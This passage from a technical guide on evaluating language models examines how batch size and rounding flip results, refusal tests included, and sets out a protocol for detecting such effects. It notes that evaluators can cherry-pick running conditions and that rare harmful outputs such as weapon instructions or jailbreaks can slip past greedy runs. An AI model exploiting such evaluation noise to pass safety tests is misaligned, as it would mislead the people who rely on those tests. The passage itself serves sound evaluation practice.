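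Borderline cases also let evaluators choose the answer they want. If a model passes in half of all running conditions, an evaluator who tries four batch sizes and reports the best result will get a pass 94 percent of the time. The evaluator should therefore set the batch size for the official run in advance.

Rare, severe failures matter even when they barely change the average score. If one prompt in 10,000 produces usable weapon instructions only in large batches, the score moves by 0.01 percentage points, too little for a statistical test to detect. Kadadekar argues that refusals should be judged by whether the model consistently refuses prompts it should always refuse. The evaluator has to read each response that switches between refusal and compliance when the batch size changes.

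Batching noise affects comparisons between nearly equal models mainly when the models are closely related. For separately trained models, Wang finds that the standard error of the difference is usually about as large as that of one model's score. Batching noise adds little to that. But an original model and its compressed version agree on most items, so noise makes up more of the difference between them. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested a 9-billion-parameter model that chooses from fixed options. A 4-bit version chose differently from the original in 139 of 2,400 cases, and restarting the server that ran the 4-bit version changed 20 choices.

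### A protocol

The following steps assume an open model on the evaluator's own server and greedy decoding.

1. Repeat one condition to get a baseline. The evaluator should run the same items at the same batch-size limit at least three times, restarting the server each time. Rane's three restarts differed on anything from 25 to 62 of 3,380 items, depending on the pair. When Rane used only the quietest pair as the baseline, the test rejected a server whose settings had not changed. On hosted services the repeats should cover several days, since Suzuki found label changes that appeared only between days.

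2. Change only the batch size. On most servers this means changing the limit on simultaneous requests and leaving everything else alone. *Dating the Model (2026)* shows why the rest has to stay fixed. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across batch sizes from 1 to 128 was 0.61 percent of the average, compared with 0.52 percent across number formats and 0.78 percent across dates in the system prompt. A test that runs over several days therefore needs a fixed date in the prompt. The sizes should include the one that users get, and each size needs its own repeats. Blagojevich and Sunderland found 8 flips in one model and 15 in another between batch sizes 1 and 8, but their comparison combined the change of size with a rerun.

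3. Randomise the order of the items in every run. Besides breaking up topics, as in batch jobs, this shows how many flips come from ordinary reshuffling. In Rane's experiment, changing only the order flipped 1.72 percent of scores, while lowering the limit from 128 requests to 16 flipped 1.47 percent. The lower limit therefore had no visible effect of its own. Alternating small and large batches over time keeps a gradual change in the server from looking like a batch effect.

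4. Include capability controls, such as multiple-choice questions. If these flip as often as the refusals do, the model is unstable in general and its refusals aren't especially fragile. A refusal test also needs harmless prompts, or the evaluator can't tell better judgement from more refusing.

5. Recheck the flipped items by hand. Only 17 of Kadadekar's 63 candidates survived this step. The reviewer shouldn't know which answer came from which condition, and should also read some items that didn't flip, to find changes that the scorer missed. Before that, the evaluator can score one set of saved answers twice to see whether the grader itself is stable. When Rane did so with 10,140 answers, no score changed.

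6. Verify that the requests truly shared a batch. A limit of 32 doesn't mean that 32 requests ran together, and Kadadekar could confirm shared batches in only 22.1 percent of the cases checked. The server's log of running requests at each step gives the actual batch sizes. Rane read the server's counters before and after each task, which confirmed that every setting under test had been in use. The counters also showed about 1,950 interrupted requests in most runs, but only 34 with the limit of 16, so changing the limit had changed more than the batch size.

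7. Count timeouts and truncated answers separately for each condition. Larger batches slow every request down. In the earlier H100 example, a 4,000-token answer takes 20 seconds at batch size 1 and 94 seconds at 240. With a time limit of 60 seconds, the longest answers would fail only in the large batch, and McNemar's test would report a shift that has nothing to do with rounding.

8. Report the set-up and the counts. The list should include:
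   - the model, the server software and their versions
   - the number format of the weights and of the KV cache
   - the type and number of GPUs
   - the limit on simultaneous requests and the batch sizes that occurred
   - prefix caching, batch-invariant mode and the token limit
   - the number of runs, and the flips in each direction.

That list should also include the kernels, if the evaluator can identify them. Blagojevich and Sunderland used a version of Hugging Face's transformers library that silently selected one of three implementations of a layer, depending on which packages were installed. Switching between two of them changed 10 of 2,400 decisions in one model and 14 in another.

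The evaluator should decide before the run how large a shift would matter, because a high p-value doesn't prove there is no effect. Rane accepts a setting only if the 90 percent interval for the change in accuracy lies within one point of zero. In the example with nine flips against three, the interval runs from about 0.0 to 0.6 points, so any shift is smaller than one point, even though the data don't establish that there is one. Testing five batch sizes separately at the 5 percent level could raise the chance of a false alarm to 23 percent, so the evaluator needs either one main comparison or a stricter significance level for each.

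If a batch effect appears, repeating the comparison with batch-invariant kernels helps find the cause. Rane did this for seven server settings that should leave greedy answers unchanged, including the lower limit on requests. All seven reproduced the reference text on every item, so their earlier flips had come from rounding. The 8-bit KV cache still flipped 3.9 percent of scores because it changes the stored numbers. Flips that persist under these kernels when the batch size changes would point to a fault such as a wrong mask.

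### Repeatability and coverage

Joshi and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* against making identical outputs the goal of an evaluation, because a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers and one fixed answer per prompt hides most of it. They report that some jailbreaks and toxic outputs appear only when evaluators sample many answers and vary the prompt, so deterministic runs underestimate the risk. They distinguish identical outputs from two weaker goals: a stable distribution of answers across seeds, hardware and batches, and a stable meaning even when the wording changes.

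Greedy decoding can miss harmful answers that users will see. If users who sample at the normal temperature get a harmful answer to some prompt 1 percent of the time, a greedy run will probably never show it. An evaluator needs about 300 sampled answers to that prompt for a 95 percent chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once.

The need to see a model's range of behaviour is a weak argument against batch-invariant kernels, because ordinary batching changes which token is chosen only when the top candidates are nearly tied. If one token has a probability of 1 percent and its only rival has 99 percent, their logits differ by 4.6, which is far too much for rounding errors to reverse. With batch-invariant kernels and a different recorded seed for each of 300 answers, the evaluator can see the range of behaviour and still reproduce any answer exactly.

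Repeatability and coverage are separate aims, and a laboratory can pursue both. Joshi and colleagues call identical outputs extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing (checking that an update hasn't broken anything) and some scientific audits. Paired greedy runs work well for detecting a batch effect because they remove sampling noise. If 10 percent of labels differed between two sampled runs, the smallest detectable shift on 10,000 items would be 0.9 points, compared with 0.24 points at a flip rate of 0.75 percent. To estimate how often users will get a harmful answer, the laboratory should sample many answers per prompt at the temperature users get.
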